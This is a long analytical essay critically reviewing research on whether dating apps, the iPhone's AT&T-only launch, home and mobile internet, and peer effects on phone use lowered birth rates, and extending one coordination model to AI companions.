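
The mobile result depends on a doubtful instrument. To avoid confusing cause and effect, Ershov and colleagues predicted app use in each county from app use in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away. But neighbouring counties also share housing markets, employers and, in 2020 and 2021, pandemic restrictions, all of which could affect marriages. Their placebo test replaced the neighbours with a randomly chosen county and found no effect. It would find no effect even if neighbouring counties shared such shocks, so it doesn't rule them out. The effect is also suspiciously large. If it held for bigger changes in app use, doubling use would cut marriages by about 24 percent.

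### AI matchmakers, coaches and practice partners

An AI matchmaker that reads thousands of profiles, or chats with candidates on the user's behalf, would make searching even easier. On its own, this would have the same effect as dating apps, giving people more candidates and more reason to hold out. Chatbots could also make each candidate harder to judge, because a charming message reveals little about its sender if software wrote it. A matchmaker could help more if it could predict which couples will get along after a year of living together. Even then, simulations by Ershov and colleagues suggest that better information can lower the number of matches, because people rule out more candidates in advance.

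Coaching and practice conversations work differently, since they could help someone who rarely meets anyone. A shy man who speaks to two eligible women a year, with the same one-in-25 chance of success with each as Anna had at the start, can expect to wait twelve and a half years. If practising with a chatbot gives him the confidence to speak to six a year, his wait falls to about four years. He may become choosier too, but someone with so few options probably has less reason to.

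Coaching a man would affect the number of couples less than it affects his own chances of finding a partner. If the woman he meets would otherwise have found another partner, his success leaves another man single. Coaching adds a couple only if she would also have stayed single, or if both of them pair up sooner. A trial comparing coached men with uncoached men could therefore show a large benefit even if the total number of couples did not change.

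Such a trial would also need to run long enough to show whether participants go on dates, form relationships and are still in them a year or two later. These outcomes matter more for births than confidence straight after a practice session, which is easier to measure. Practice could even make relationships less likely if the chatbot is so patient and agreeable that real dates seem worse by comparison, or if users never move on to dating people.

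How much home internet and dating apps could raise births depends on why births are low. Better matchmaking would have done little to prevent the recent fall in births in Finland, where couples kept forming at much the same rate, but it may raise births more in the United States.

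## The iPhone's launch on a single network and the dispute over its effect on births

US births began to fall after 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone, the first modern smartphone. A severe recession started that December, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the iPhone caused the decline. Until February 2011, a contract limited the iPhone in the US to AT&T's mobile network, which covered only parts of the country. Myers and Hooper compared births in areas with and without AT&T coverage and concluded that the iPhone explains between a third and a half of the fall in births from 2007 to 2011.

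The iPhone's launch on AT&T alone allows the most direct estimate of how a personal device affects births, and a phone is a closer precedent for AI companions than a family television. Births fell faster where AT&T had coverage, especially among teenagers and women in their early twenties. But the iPhone is only one possible reason, and the evidence that it explains up to half of the decline is weak.

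### Where people could use an iPhone

The first iPhone cost $499, plus at least $60 a month for two years, and it was of little use without mobile broadband. Myers and Hooper used AT&T's coverage map for the end of 2010 to pick out 914 counties where the network reached more than 90 percent of residents and 1,399 where it reached less than 10 percent. They left out the 794 counties in between. The network covered all of South Dakota, for example, but none of Montana. The iPhone could not have affected births until 2008, because of the nine months between conception and birth.

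Phones running Google's Android system complicate the comparison. T-Mobile began selling them in October 2008, but it served mostly the same places as AT&T. Sprint and Verizon, which covered many of the counties that AT&T did not, followed in October and November 2009. People in those comparison counties could then buy smartphones too, which should make the iPhone's effect look smaller than it was.

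Between 2007 and 2011, the teenage birth rate fell by 26.0 percent in high-coverage counties and by 13.8 percent in low-coverage ones. Among women in their twenties, the rate fell by 14.6 percent and 10.0 percent, respectively. Among women in their thirties, it fell by 1.2 percent in high-coverage counties but rose by 3.8 percent in low-coverage ones.

These differences don't by themselves show that the iPhone lowered births, because AT&T built its network where the customers were. In the average high-coverage county, 66 percent of people lived in urban areas and the median household income was $74,000. In the average low-coverage county, the figures were 28 percent and $56,300. Births might have fallen faster in high-coverage counties even without the iPhone.

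### Two ways to find comparable counties

Myers and Hooper tried to solve this problem by giving some low-coverage counties more weight than others, and they did it in two ways.

The first method, an entropy-balanced Poisson event study, gives extra weight to the low-coverage counties that look most like the high-coverage ones, so that the two groups have the same average urban share, Black share, Hispanic share and Republican vote. The researchers then measure how far births in the two groups diverged after 2007, adjusting for unemployment, poverty, income, house prices and anything that affected a whole state in a given year.

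The second method, synthetic difference-in-differences, matches counties on their past birth trends. Suppose that before the iPhone, births in the high-coverage counties were falling by 1 per 1,000 women a year, while births in one low-coverage county fell by 2 a year and births in another rose by 2. An average that gives the first low-coverage county three quarters of the weight and the second one quarter also falls by 1 a year, so it can be used to estimate what would have happened in the high-coverage counties without the iPhone. The actual calculation does this with all 1,399 counties and gives more weight to the earlier years that best predict the later ones.

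Both methods give the average change in the birth rate over 2008 to 2011:

| Age | Matched on characteristics | Matched on past trends |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0% (not statistically significant) | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
| 35–39 | −1.4% (not statistically significant) | −1.3% |
| 40–44 | −6.4% (not statistically significant) | −2.5% |

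With the second method, births to women of all ages fell by 4.8 percent. The fall was similar for white women (4.2 percent) and Hispanic women (4.9 percent), but births to Black women rose by a statistically insignificant 1.0 percent. Myers and Hooper admit that this is hard to reconcile with a general effect of smartphones. They suggest that Black Americans may have been more likely to choose Android phones, or that births to Black women were already following a different trend before 2007 and the method failed to correct for it. If the second explanation is right, the same failure could affect the estimates for the other groups.

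### From county estimates to half of the decline

To convert these percentages into a share of the national decline, Myers and Hooper assumed that the effect was proportional to coverage, so a county with 50 percent coverage had half the effect of one with full coverage. They then added back the births they estimated the iPhone had prevented in each county and recalculated the national rate.

The teenage birth rate fell from 41.5 births per 1,000 in 2007 to 31.2 in 2011. They calculate that without the iPhone it would have fallen only to 33.4 by the first method and 34.4 by the second. By these estimates, the iPhone accounts for 2.2 to 3.2 of the 10.3-point decline, or 21 to 31 percent. The general fertility rate (GFR) fell by 6.2 births per 1,000 women, and the iPhone accounts for 2.1 to 3.2 of them, which is the widely reported 33 to 52 percent.

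The share is higher for all women than for teenagers, even though teenagers responded so strongly, because it includes women aged 30 to 44. Their birth rate rose slightly, from 50.4 to 50.8, but Myers and Hooper estimate that it would have reached 52.2 to 52.6 without the iPhone, and they count the missing increase towards the iPhone's share of the overall decline. Since these women are about half of all women aged 15 to 44, this adds roughly 0.7 to 0.9 births per 1,000 to the decline attributed to the iPhone. Leaving it out would lower the range to about 23 to 37 percent. There is a case for doing so, because Myers and Hooper rest their main claims on women under 25 and urge caution about the results at older ages.

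The range also covers only the years up to 2011. The GFR fell by about 16 births per 1,000 between 2007 and 2025, and around 10 of those came after 2011. Even if the estimate is right, it accounts for only 13 to 20 percent of the whole decline. Smartphones may have had a larger or smaller effect later, when nearly everyone had one, but this method can't measure that because no counties were left without them. The demographer Jenn Dowd, in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, objects that the study's abstract invites confusion on this point, since it opens with the decline since 2007 and then gives the iPhone's share without saying which years it refers to.

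Nor do four years of births show whether women had fewer children in the end.

### How strongly would each couple have to respond?

Myers and Hooper offer a rough check on whether their results are plausible. Suppose that a share π of possible couples is exposed to the iPhone, and that each exposed couple has a fraction δ fewer births than it would have had otherwise. If births without the iPhone are set at 1, unexposed couples contribute 1 − π and exposed couples contribute π(1 − δ). The total is

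(1 − π) + π(1 − δ) = 1 − πδ

so births fall by πδ. If a fifth of couples are exposed and each has 10 percent fewer births, for example, births fall by 2 percent.

A survey in May 2011 found that 12.0 percent of women and 13.1 percent of men aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone. Nearly all of these owners presumably lived in places with AT&T coverage, so ownership rates there would have been about 14.0 percent for women and 15.2 percent for men. If people pair up regardless of what phone they have, the chance that neither partner owns an iPhone is 0.860 × 0.848 = 0.73, so π, the chance that at least one does, is 0.27.

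By 2011, the estimated effect at these ages had grown to 3.7 percent with the first method and 10.1 percent with the second. Dividing by 0.27 gives a δ of 14 to 37 percent, which is how much lower births would need to be among couples with at least one iPhone. The same calculation gives 40 to 56 percent for teenagers and about 5 to 14 percent for women aged 25 to 39.

Myers and Hooper consider the range for women in their early twenties plausible, but it depends on generous assumptions. In 2011 the iPhone was expensive, and people tend to date others with similar incomes. If iPhone owners had paired only with other owners, π would be about 0.15, and δ would have to be 25 to 69 percent.

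The bigger problem is that ownership was much lower in the earlier years. Marginal Revolution's *A simple reason for skepticism about the iPhones/fertility link* (2026), a blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen, puts the share of American adults with an iPhone subscription at 1.6 percent in 2008, 3.6 percent in 2009 and 5.5 percent in 2010. When Myers and Hooper stopped their analysis at 2009, the second method still gave a fall of 4.2 percent at ages 20 to 24. Most babies born in 2008 and 2009 were conceived before the end of 2008. Ownership at the 2008 level, adjusted for coverage as before, gives a π of only 0.037. Dividing 4.2 percent by that gives a δ of 114 percent, which is impossible because births cannot fall by more than 100 percent. If people in their early twenties were twice as likely as other adults to own an iPhone, δ would still be almost 60 percent.

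Myers and Hooper reply that an iPhone affects more people than its owner. If a party never happens because a few friends stay at home with their phones, two people who might have met there don't meet, even if neither has an iPhone. The number of owners would then understate the number of couples exposed. This kind of effect is central to Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's own account of smartphones and births.

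This answer helps, but probably not enough for 2008. In a group of ten friends, the chance that at least one had an iPhone was then about 17 percent. For births to fall by 4.2 percent overall, all the couples who might have formed in groups with an iPhone would need to have a quarter fewer births, typically because one friend out of ten had the phone. An economist writing on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics also finds the implied spillovers implausibly large. Dowd points out that spillovers also fit badly with the assumption that the effect is proportional to coverage, since a phone should matter more where many other people have one.

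The early iPhone could also do much less than a smartphone today. The first model used a network too slow for streaming video, and it had no app store until July 2008. Instagram launched in October 2010, and Snapchat launched after the period the study covers. Dowd finds it believable that smartphones affected births in the 2010s, when people used them for dating, entertainment and constant messaging, but much less believable that they did so in 2008.

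### Cities, income and the recession

If the iPhone did not cause the whole difference between the counties, something else that differed between them must have caused the rest. The obvious candidate is whatever made births fall faster in cities. Sex, Drugs and Economics cites figures showing that the total fertility rate fell by 18 percent in large metropolitan counties between 2007 and 2017, but by 12 percent in rural ones.

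Matching on characteristics was supposed to deal with this, but very few counties were both urban and out of AT&T's reach. The weights therefore fall so heavily on a small number of them that the comparison is only about as precise as one with 77 equally weighted counties. Any unusual change in births in those few counties could distort the result. The comparison group was also much poorer, because Myers and Hooper did not match counties on income. After weighting, its median household income was $57,900, compared with $74,000 in the high-coverage group.

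Myers and Hooper adjusted for income and other economic conditions separately. Without any adjustments, births fell by 6.9 percent at ages 15 to 19 and 5.8 percent at ages 20 to 24. With all the adjustments, they fell by 4.5 and 3.2 percent. Myers and Hooper describe their estimates as stable, since all are negative and statistically significant at these ages. But adjusting for the differences they could measure removed between a third and nearly half of the effect, so differences they could not measure might account for more of it.

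The first method also shows births among younger women starting to fall in the high-coverage counties in 2006, relative to the comparison group, which the iPhone cannot have caused. Myers and Hooper say this early decline explains why their two methods disagree by a factor of about two. They argue that the smaller estimates are better if the decline had ended by 2007, and the larger ones are better if it reflected a continuing difference between the counties. The second claim is puzzling, because if births in the high-coverage counties would have kept falling faster anyway, less of the later decline should be due to the iPhone.

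They prefer the second method because it does not depend on the 77 counties and matches past birth trends directly. But it can only use births from 2003 to 2007. Dowd notes that national birth rates barely changed in those years, which means many mixtures of counties would fit them well without predicting later births well.

The Great Recession followed, lasting from December 2007 to June 2009. The housing crash was worst in metropolitan areas, where AT&T also had its best coverage, so a fall in births caused by lost jobs and homes could look like an effect of the iPhone. Myers and Hooper adjusted for local unemployment, poverty, income and house prices, and the second method still gave falls of about 7 percent among teenagers and 6 percent at ages 20 to 24. This answers part of the objection, but couples in cities may have reacted more strongly than couples elsewhere to the same rise in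 unemployment.

In an article for ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Myers and Hooper add that births kept falling after the recession ended. This is good evidence that the recession doesn't explain the whole decline since 2007. But it does little to rule out the recession as a cause of the decline from 2008 to 2011, when the economy was still weak. All of their estimates cover that period.

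The similar declines across groups fit the recession better than the iPhone. Births fell by 3.9 percent among married women and 4.3 percent among unmarried women, and first births fell by almost the same amount as later ones. A phone that kept people from meeting should mainly reduce first births and births outside marriage, at least for the first few years. Money worries could easily make a married couple put off a second child. Couples with iPhones may have had less sex, but that would be a different explanation from people failing to meet.

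Other changes may also have affected births. Sex, Drugs and Economics mentions that 17-year-olds gained easier access to emergency contraception in 2009 and that immigration from Latin America slowed after the recession. Myers and Hooper include state rules on emergency contraception and the Hispanic share of the population in some of their analyses, but the share of the whole population only roughly reflects changes among young women.

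In a comment on Dowd's article, Myers and Hooper agreed that random assignment of smartphones would be better and announced a revision. It will allow birth trends to differ with population density, use a longer period before the iPhone and estimate the effect separately by how urban a county is. They also compared more and less urban counties within the low-coverage group, where there should be no iPhone effect, and called the new results "reassuring". Michigan Public's *Can smartphones help explain the drop in birth rates?* (2026) reports that the findings held after controlling for population density. These are the right checks, but Myers and Hooper had not posted the revised paper with the National Bureau of Economic Research by late August 2026, so outsiders could not yet judge the results.

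Dowd proposes another, more informative test. If AT&T coverage also predicts home foreclosures, unemployment or drug overdoses after 2007, its link with births probably reflects the recession. If it predicts only births, the case that the iPhone affected them becomes much stronger.

### What the placebo tests found

Myers and Hooper ran two kinds of placebo test. In one, they moved the iPhone's launch to an earlier year, between 2003 and 2006. The second method passed at the younger ages, where the false dates gave smaller effects than the real one. The first method failed because, in five of the six age groups, at least one false date produced a larger effect than the real launch did in its first year. At ages 20 to 24, for example, a false launch date of 2006 produced an estimated 3.9 percent drop in births.

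These tests use only births up to 2007, so even a perfect result would not have resolved the main doubt, which is whether the counties began to differ when the recession started.

The other kind of test uses rival networks. Verizon and Sprint had no iPhone during the period studied and no Android phones until late 2009. If good mobile coverage merely marked places where births were about to fall, births in 2008 and 2009 should have fallen in areas covered by Verizon and Sprint too. Myers and Hooper used only counties where AT&T had little or no coverage, so that the iPhone would not affect the results.

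| Network | Age | 2008–2009, before Android could affect births | 2011, after Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 15–19 | +0.6% | −3.2% |
| Verizon | 20–24 | −0.4% | +1.3% |
| Sprint | 15–19 | −1.4% | −7.7%* |
| Sprint | 20–24 | −3.1%* | −7.7%* |

\* Statistically significant

The results for teenagers are the best evidence in the study. Teenage births did not clearly fall in Sprint or Verizon areas before smartphones arrived, although the recession had begun, but by 2011 they had fallen sharply in Sprint areas. In ProMarket, Myers and Hooper write that the rivals' coverage "did nothing to births" during AT&T's exclusive years, which is too strong. Births at ages 20 to 24 fell significantly in Sprint areas before smartphones arrived. In Verizon areas, births at ages 25 to 39 fell by 3 to 5 percent in the same period, more than the iPhone's estimated effect at most of those ages, which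 is why Myers and Hooper are cautious about the results for older women.

The 2011 figures also seem inconsistent. Verizon promoted its first major Android phone with a campaign costing about $100 million, yet births at ages 20 to 24 did not fall in its areas. In Sprint areas they fell by nearly 8 percent, little more than a year after Android could first have affected them. It is hard to see why Android phones would affect births so much on one network and not at all on the other. The Sprint estimate is also based on only 156 counties.

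Counties with Verizon or Sprint but no AT&T were mostly rural, so they don't show how births would have changed during the recession in the cities and suburbs where the housing crash was worst.

### Time with friends, sex and pornography

Myers and Hooper suggest three ways the iPhone could have lowered births, and support them with national surveys. People may have spent less time together in person, used pornography as a substitute for sex with a partner, or found it easier to learn about contraception and abortion.

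Between 2003 and 2024, the time Americans aged 15 to 19 spent with friends in person, outside work and class, fell from 141 minutes a day to 43. It fell from 107 to 49 minutes at ages 20 to 24 and from 65 to 34 at ages 25 to 29. Time spent alone rose by 26 percent among teenagers and by 70 percent among people in their early thirties.

Sexual activity changed in a less uniform way. These figures for women come from the National Survey of Family Growth, a large government survey:

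| Age | Had sex in the past month, 2002 | Had sex in the past month, 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 24% | 25% |
| 20–24 | 59% | 54% |
| 25–29 | 75% | 61% |
| 30–34 | 75% | 65% |

In another survey, the share of men aged 18 to 24 who had not had sex in the past year rose from 19 percent in 2000–2002 to 31 percent in 2016–2018. Pornography became more popular over roughly the same period. Google searches for "porn" more than doubled as a share of all US searches between 2007 and 2011. The share of people aged 30 to 34 who had watched an X-rated film in the past year rose from 30 to 52 percent between 2000 and 2018.

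None of this tests the proposed mechanisms, as Myers and Hooper acknowledge. The surveys show that social life changed across the country, but not whether it changed faster where people could use an iPhone. Much else happened over those two decades, including the spread of home broadband and streaming, and a pandemic.

Most of the fall in socialising also came too late to explain births that didn't happen in 2009. Dowd points out that time with friends was fairly flat between 2008 and 2011, and that teenagers spent less time alone in those years. The fall in socialising may well help explain the later decline in births, which the AT&T comparison does not cover.

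The estimated effects on births are largest for teenagers, apart from some imprecise figures for women over 40. The surveys are evidence against lost social contact as the explanation for teenagers. Teenage girls were about as likely to have had sex in the past month in 2017–2019 as in 2002, but they used contraception more. Among those who had had sex, the share who used it the last time rose from 84 to 94 percent. The share of all teenage girls who had recently had sex without it fell from 4.6 to 1.6 percent. Phones may have contributed by making information easier to find, but contraceptive use was already rising before 2007.

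Myers and Hooper tried to link socialising to AT&T coverage, using time diaries from 41,103 people. They estimated that full coverage, compared with none, reduced time spent with friends by 20.5 percent among teenagers and 5.7 percent among people aged 20 to 24, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Each person filled in a diary for only one day, and most saw no friends that day. For 60 percent of people, the researchers had to estimate local coverage from an average over several counties.

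So the study does not establish which mechanism was at work, and its relevance to AI depends on the answer. If phones lowered births by replacing time spent with other people, a chatbot that people treat as a friend or partner could do the same. If phones helped teenagers avoid unwanted pregnancies, there is much less reason to expect AI companions to have a similar effect on adults.

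## Why one person's screen time affects other people's chances to meet

If most of a teenager's friends spend Friday evening at home on their phones, going out is less fun for her, and next week she may stay in too. Myers and Hooper relied on this kind of effect when they argued that the iPhone could lower births among people who didn't own one. *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) presents a model of this effect in which a small fall in phone prices can suddenly empty the places where young people meet.

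### A choice between friends and phones

In the model, each young person decides whether to spend free time with friends in person or in contact with them by phone. The two options are worth:

in person: α(1 − m) + θ

by phone: β + δm − p

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | Share of the person's peers who are on the phone, from 0 to 1 |
| α | How much better going out is when all peers are out than when none are |
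| θ | The person's own taste for going out, which varies from person to person |
| β | What the phone is worth with no friends on it |
| δ | How much more the phone is worth when all peers are on it |
| p | Price of the phone, adjusted for quality |

This δ is unrelated to the δ in the iPhone calculation, which was the fraction of births that exposed couples lost.

A person chooses the phone if θ is below a cut-off of β − p − α + (α + δ)m. The cut-off rises when more friends are on the phone, because the phone becomes more useful (δ) and going out becomes less enjoyable (α).

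In an illustration, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo set α to 1, β to 1.5 and δ to 2, and let tastes follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, with a scale of 0.30. If the price is 2, tastes are centred on zero and half of all peers are on the phone, the cut-off is exactly 0, so half of people choose the phone and nothing changes. But if 55 percent of peers are on the phone, the cut-off rises to 0.15 and 62 percent of people choose it. That draws in still more people, until about 99 percent are on the phone. If only 45 percent start there, the same process runs in reverse and ends at about 1 percent. Phone use therefore moves away from an even split after any small change and settles at one of these two stable end points.

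Whether two stable outcomes can exist depends on how many people are close to indifferent. One more percentage point of peers on the phone raises the cut-off by (α + δ)/100. The share of people who then switch to the phone is (α + δ)/100 times the density of tastes at the cut-off, which measures how concentrated people's tastes are around that point. If (α + δ) times the peak density is more than 1, each additional point of phone users can lead more than one further point to switch, and two stable outcomes exist over some range of prices. A logistic curve with a scale of 0.30 has a peak density of 0.83, so the product here is 3 × 0.83 = 2.5.

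A steady fall in price can then cause a sudden change. With the same values, and starting from a time when hardly anyone is on the phone, the outcomes are:

| Price | Share on the phone |
|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.7% |
| 1.50 | 6% |
| 1.46 | 10% |
| 1.45 | 99.9% |

If the price falls just below 1.46, an outcome where most people go out together is no longer possible. Raising the price slightly would not bring that outcome back, because people would start going out again only once the price exceeded 2.54. For the same reason, parents who take away one teenager's phone achieve little if all her friends are still at home on theirs.

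To link phone use to births, the model assumes that conceptions happen only during time spent together in person, so conceptions are proportional to 1 − m. This assumption is reasonable for unplanned teenage pregnancies but not for couples who live together.

Teenagers' time with friends fell over many years, much more slowly than the model implies. Separate groups of friends may have switched at different times, which would make the national decline gradual, but also hard to tell from an ordinary trend. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo date the switch to 2006 or 2007, when ownership of any mobile phone passed half of US teenagers. They point out that teenage births, sexual activity, violent-crime arrests, depression and suicide all changed course around then. This is suggestive, but the recession began at about the same time, and the model strictly predicts a jump in these figures, not a change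 in their slope.

### Teenage births and hilly counties

Teenage births fell faster almost everywhere after 2007. In 19 rich countries, the median decline went from about 2 percent a year before the iPhone to 7 percent a few years after. The decline also sped up in Australia, which had no recession in 2008 or 2009, and this is good evidence that the recession was not the only cause. But nearly all these countries got the iPhone in 2007 or 2008, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of phones from that of anything else that spread worldwide in those years.

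For stronger evidence, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use rugged terrain as an instrumental variable in 3,084 US counties. Rugged counties had less broadband and less 4G, the fast mobile network that opened in the US in December 2010, because networks cost more to build there. The researchers test whether coverage affected the change in the teenage birth rate from 2003 to 2018. They also follow counties year by year to see whether births fall in the four years after coverage improves, and do the same for conceptions under 18 in 294 English local authorities.

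| Comparison | Technology | Change in teenage births or conceptions for 10 points more coverage |
|---|---|---|
| US, using terrain | Broadband | −18.9% |
| US, using terrain | 4G | −9.8% |
| US, within counties | Broadband | −0.83% |
| US, within counties | 4G | −0.07% |
| England, within local authorities | 4G | −5.7% |

All five estimates are negative, but they differ greatly in size. Broadband coverage rose by about 55 percentage points in the smartphone era. The terrain estimate implies that this cut teenage births by around 65 percent, nearly all of the actual fall, while the within-county estimate implies 4.6 percent. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo explain that the terrain method captures long-run differences between places, while the within-county method captures changes over a few years. Slow effects could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since the estimates differ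 by a factor of 23 for broadband and 140 for 4G. The within-county effect of 4G also disappears once the analysis allows urban and rural counties to follow different trends. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo attribute this to 4G reaching cities first, which leaves little other variation in coverage to compare.

England is a useful check because contraception is free there and the data count conceptions, including those that end in abortion. Conceptions among girls under 18 fell by 69 percent between 2007 and 2020, much like US teenage births. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo describe the effect of 4G as the same in both countries, but the same method gives an English estimate about 80 times the American one. The English estimate also depends on coverage figures that they had to interpolate for 2013 to 2017. 4G can't explain how the faster decline began, because it launched in Britain after the decline had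 sped up.

### What else differs in rugged places

The terrain estimates are valid only if hills affect the change in teenage births solely through internet coverage. Brown (2026) objects in *The Smartphone Theory of Birth Rate Decline Doesn't Hold Up* that places with early 4G were denser and more liberal, and attracted ambitious young people. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo partly answer this by adjusting for population and land area. Adding controls for religion and voting changes their 4G estimate only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent.

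Income is a harder problem. Rugged counties are clearly poorer, and adjusting for income shrinks the 4G estimate by about 65 percent and the broadband estimate by 54 percent. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo leave income out because better internet may have made counties richer, in which case adjusting for it would hide part of the internet's effect. That concern is legitimate, but they acknowledge that hills also made places poor long before broadband. They adjust for each county's birth rate in 2003, which accounts for differences that existed then but not for poor and rich counties changing at different speeds afterwards. Adjusting for income in 2000 would be better, since 4G can't have affected it.

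Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's results for suicide give another reason for doubt. Using the same instrument, they estimate that 10 percentage points more 4G coverage raises teenage suicides by 2.7 to 4.0 a year per 100,000. They take this as support for their model, since isolation should reduce births and increase suicides. But in a county where coverage averaged 50 percent over the decade, the estimate implies 13 to 20 additional suicides a year per 100,000, when the average rate was 13.9. That would mean almost no teenagers would have killed themselves without 4G, which is plainly wrong. Either the effect is much smaller in most counties than in those where terrain decided coverage, or terrain is related to suicide through something other than 4G. In the second case, the estimates for births are probably too large as well.

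### Are adults affected too?

Teenagers account for a fairly small part of the fall in US births. Their birth rate fell from 41.5 per 1,000 in 2007 to 11.7 in 2025, which lowered the total fertility rate (TFR) by about 0.15, or 27 percent of the overall fall of about 0.55. The Institute for Family Studies' *U.S. Fertility Decline Is Not Due to the Drop in Teen Pregnancies* attributes 74 to 91 percent of the decline to adult women.

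Hudson and Moscoso Boedo report in the teenage study that births to women over 25 showed no response to smartphones in the typical country, and Brown cites this as evidence against the idea that phones explain the wider decline. The finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study subtracts the change in each country's overall birth rate to isolate the effect on each age group. Women over 25 have most of the babies, so their rate can't move far from the overall rate, whatever effect phones have.

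In *Wide and Shallow*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo argue that 4G affects adults, mainly because fewer of them marry. They study women born between 1985 and 1995, some of whom turned 25 before 4G arrived while others had it throughout their early twenties. Their instrument combines a county's ruggedness with the share of the years from 18 to 25 that each birth cohort spent in the 4G era. They estimate that full coverage in those years, compared with none, lowers the share of women who have ever married by 34 percentage points.

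Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's estimate of the effect of 4G on marriage is too large to be believable. The share of women who had ever married fell from about 56 percent for those born in 1985 to 35 percent for those born in 1995, a drop of 21 percentage points. They attribute 81 percent of this drop to 4G by assuming that the younger women had 50 points more coverage. But their own data show a gap of 93 points, which would imply a drop of 32 points, about one and a half times the actual drop. Many of the younger women may also still marry.

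The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the study covers thousands of counties but only eleven birth years. A test that treats the birth years as the independent observations finds almost no usable variation, and the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo respond with 500 simulated datasets built so that the instrument is valid, and these fail the test too. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove the method wrong, but the simulations don't show that the instrument is valid in the real data.

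A parallel analysis of home broadband also gives a figure of 34 points. But in that analysis rugged counties gained more broadband, when higher construction costs should have meant they gained less, and the result disappears after adjusting for education levels in 2000.

There is little direct evidence on adult births. Public data cover only 522 mostly urban counties. Terrain hardly affects broadband coverage there, so Hudson and Moscoso Boedo had to use simple adjusted comparisons. Women who had 10 percentage points more broadband coverage between ages 18 and 25 had a birth rate 1.1 percent lower at ages 20 to 24 and 0.65 percent lower at 25 to 29. When broadband improved within a county, adult births did not clearly change over the next four years.

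### Where the 43 percent comes from

The best-known estimate in *Wide and Shallow* is that digital technology explains 43 percent of the fall in US fertility since 2007. The estimate comes from a second model, in which people build close relationships by spending time on them. Closeness fades by 15 percent a year without further effort, and the chance of having a child depends on how much remains. In the model, cheaper and better phones make other uses of time more attractive, so people spend less time on relationships.

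Hudson and Moscoso Boedo chose the values of five unknowns in their model to match six US figures: the share of free time spent on screens in four different years, and the number of children per adult aged 25 to 44 in 2007 and 2024. The model reproduces the fall in children per adult, from 1.31 to 1.06, because they fitted it to those numbers. When they reran it with the price of phones relative to wages held at its 2007 level, children per adult fell only to 1.17. The gap between 1.17 and 1.06 is 43 percent of the actual decline.

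The model attributes the other 57 percent to falls in phone prices before 2007, whose effects were still unfolding. It includes no other causes, such as housing costs or changing values, so if expensive housing had produced half of the decline, the same procedure would still have attributed all of it to phones. The 43 percent is therefore an estimate of the effect that assumes phones explain the whole decline, and it cannot be evidence for that assumption.

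The model also fits the years before 2007 badly. It has the share of free time spent on screens, including television, doubling from 25 percent in 1997 to 49 percent in 2007. The lower figure is hard to believe in a country that already watched so much television. If the model were right, births should have fallen throughout that decade, but the US TFR rose slightly. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo say they do not claim to explain this period, yet more than half of the later decline depends on it.

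They also tested the model on other rich countries. It predicts that fertility across the OECD would fall by 18.5 percent between 2007 and 2023, almost exactly the actual 18.4 percent. But it predicts too much of the decline before 2019, 17.3 percent compared with the actual 10.8 percent.

Peer effects contribute almost nothing to these results. The second model includes them, but they make phones only 1.7 percent more valuable by 2024, and removing them leaves the 43 percent figure unchanged. That figure is therefore not evidence that people stay in because their friends do.

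### Mobile internet in Nigeria

There is little evidence from poorer countries on mobile internet and births. Gao, Mullally and colleagues (2025) studied the spread of 3G mobile internet in Nigeria, where women have more than five children on average. They combined coverage maps with surveys from 2013 to 2018 and compared places that got 3G at different times. Where coverage was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places), girls and women aged 12 to 20 were 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, a fall of 11 to 16 percent.

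Young women were moving in with a partner later and having their first child later, which fits a model in which phones reduce meetings but also fits other explanations. *Mobile Broadband Internet, Poverty and Labor Outcomes in Tanzania* (2021) found that 3G coverage raised employment and household spending, and having a job may give a young woman reasons to marry later. An earlier version of the Nigerian study by Gao (2025) also listed greater use of modern contraception as a cause, but the later draft found no change in use among adolescents. A delay at these ages doesn't necessarily mean fewer children in the end.

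Mobile internet could also raise births elsewhere, as home broadband may have done among German mothers by letting them work from home.

### The same model with AI companions

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo did not apply their coordination model to AI, but doing so requires only one change. Unlike a messaging app, an AI companion is just as useful to someone whose friends don't use one, so δ is 0. Here β is the quality of the companion, and m is the share of peers who stay in with one. The value of α stays the same, because an evening out is still worse when friends don't come.

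With the illustrative values from before, (α + δ) times the peak density falls from 2.5 to 1 × 0.83 = 0.83. This is below 1, so only one outcome is possible at any price. As companions become better or cheaper, more people stay in, but without a sudden shift, and people would go out again if companions became worse or more expensive.

Peer effects still amplify the change. Suppose half of people already stay in, which is where the curve is steepest, and a better companion persuades another 1 percent. Their absence makes going out less appealing and keeps a further 0.83 percent at home, which keeps another 0.69 percent at home, and so on. The total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.83) = 6 percent. At other starting points, the multiplier is

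1 ÷ (1 − m(1 − m)/0.30)

This gives about 1.2 when 5 percent of people stay in with an AI companion and 2.1 when 20 percent do. The sixfold effect also applies only to small changes. If half of people stay in and an improvement would directly persuade another 8 percent to do so, the final increase is about 28 percentage points, or 3.4 times the direct effect.

These values are only illustrative, because nobody has estimated them from data. If α were 1.5 instead of 1, the condition would be 1.25 and a sudden shift would be possible again. A sudden shift would also be possible if δ were slightly above 0.2, perhaps because having a companion becomes less embarrassing as more people have one, or because friends start to share the same AI characters. More generally, companions are less likely than phones to cause a sudden shift, as long as their appeal depends less on friends using them too.

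The calculation also assumes that people who spend an evening with an AI companion would otherwise have gone out. If they would have stayed in scrolling or watching television, their friends lose no company, so there is no initial drop in socializing to amplify.

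## AI companions: who uses them and whether they displace people

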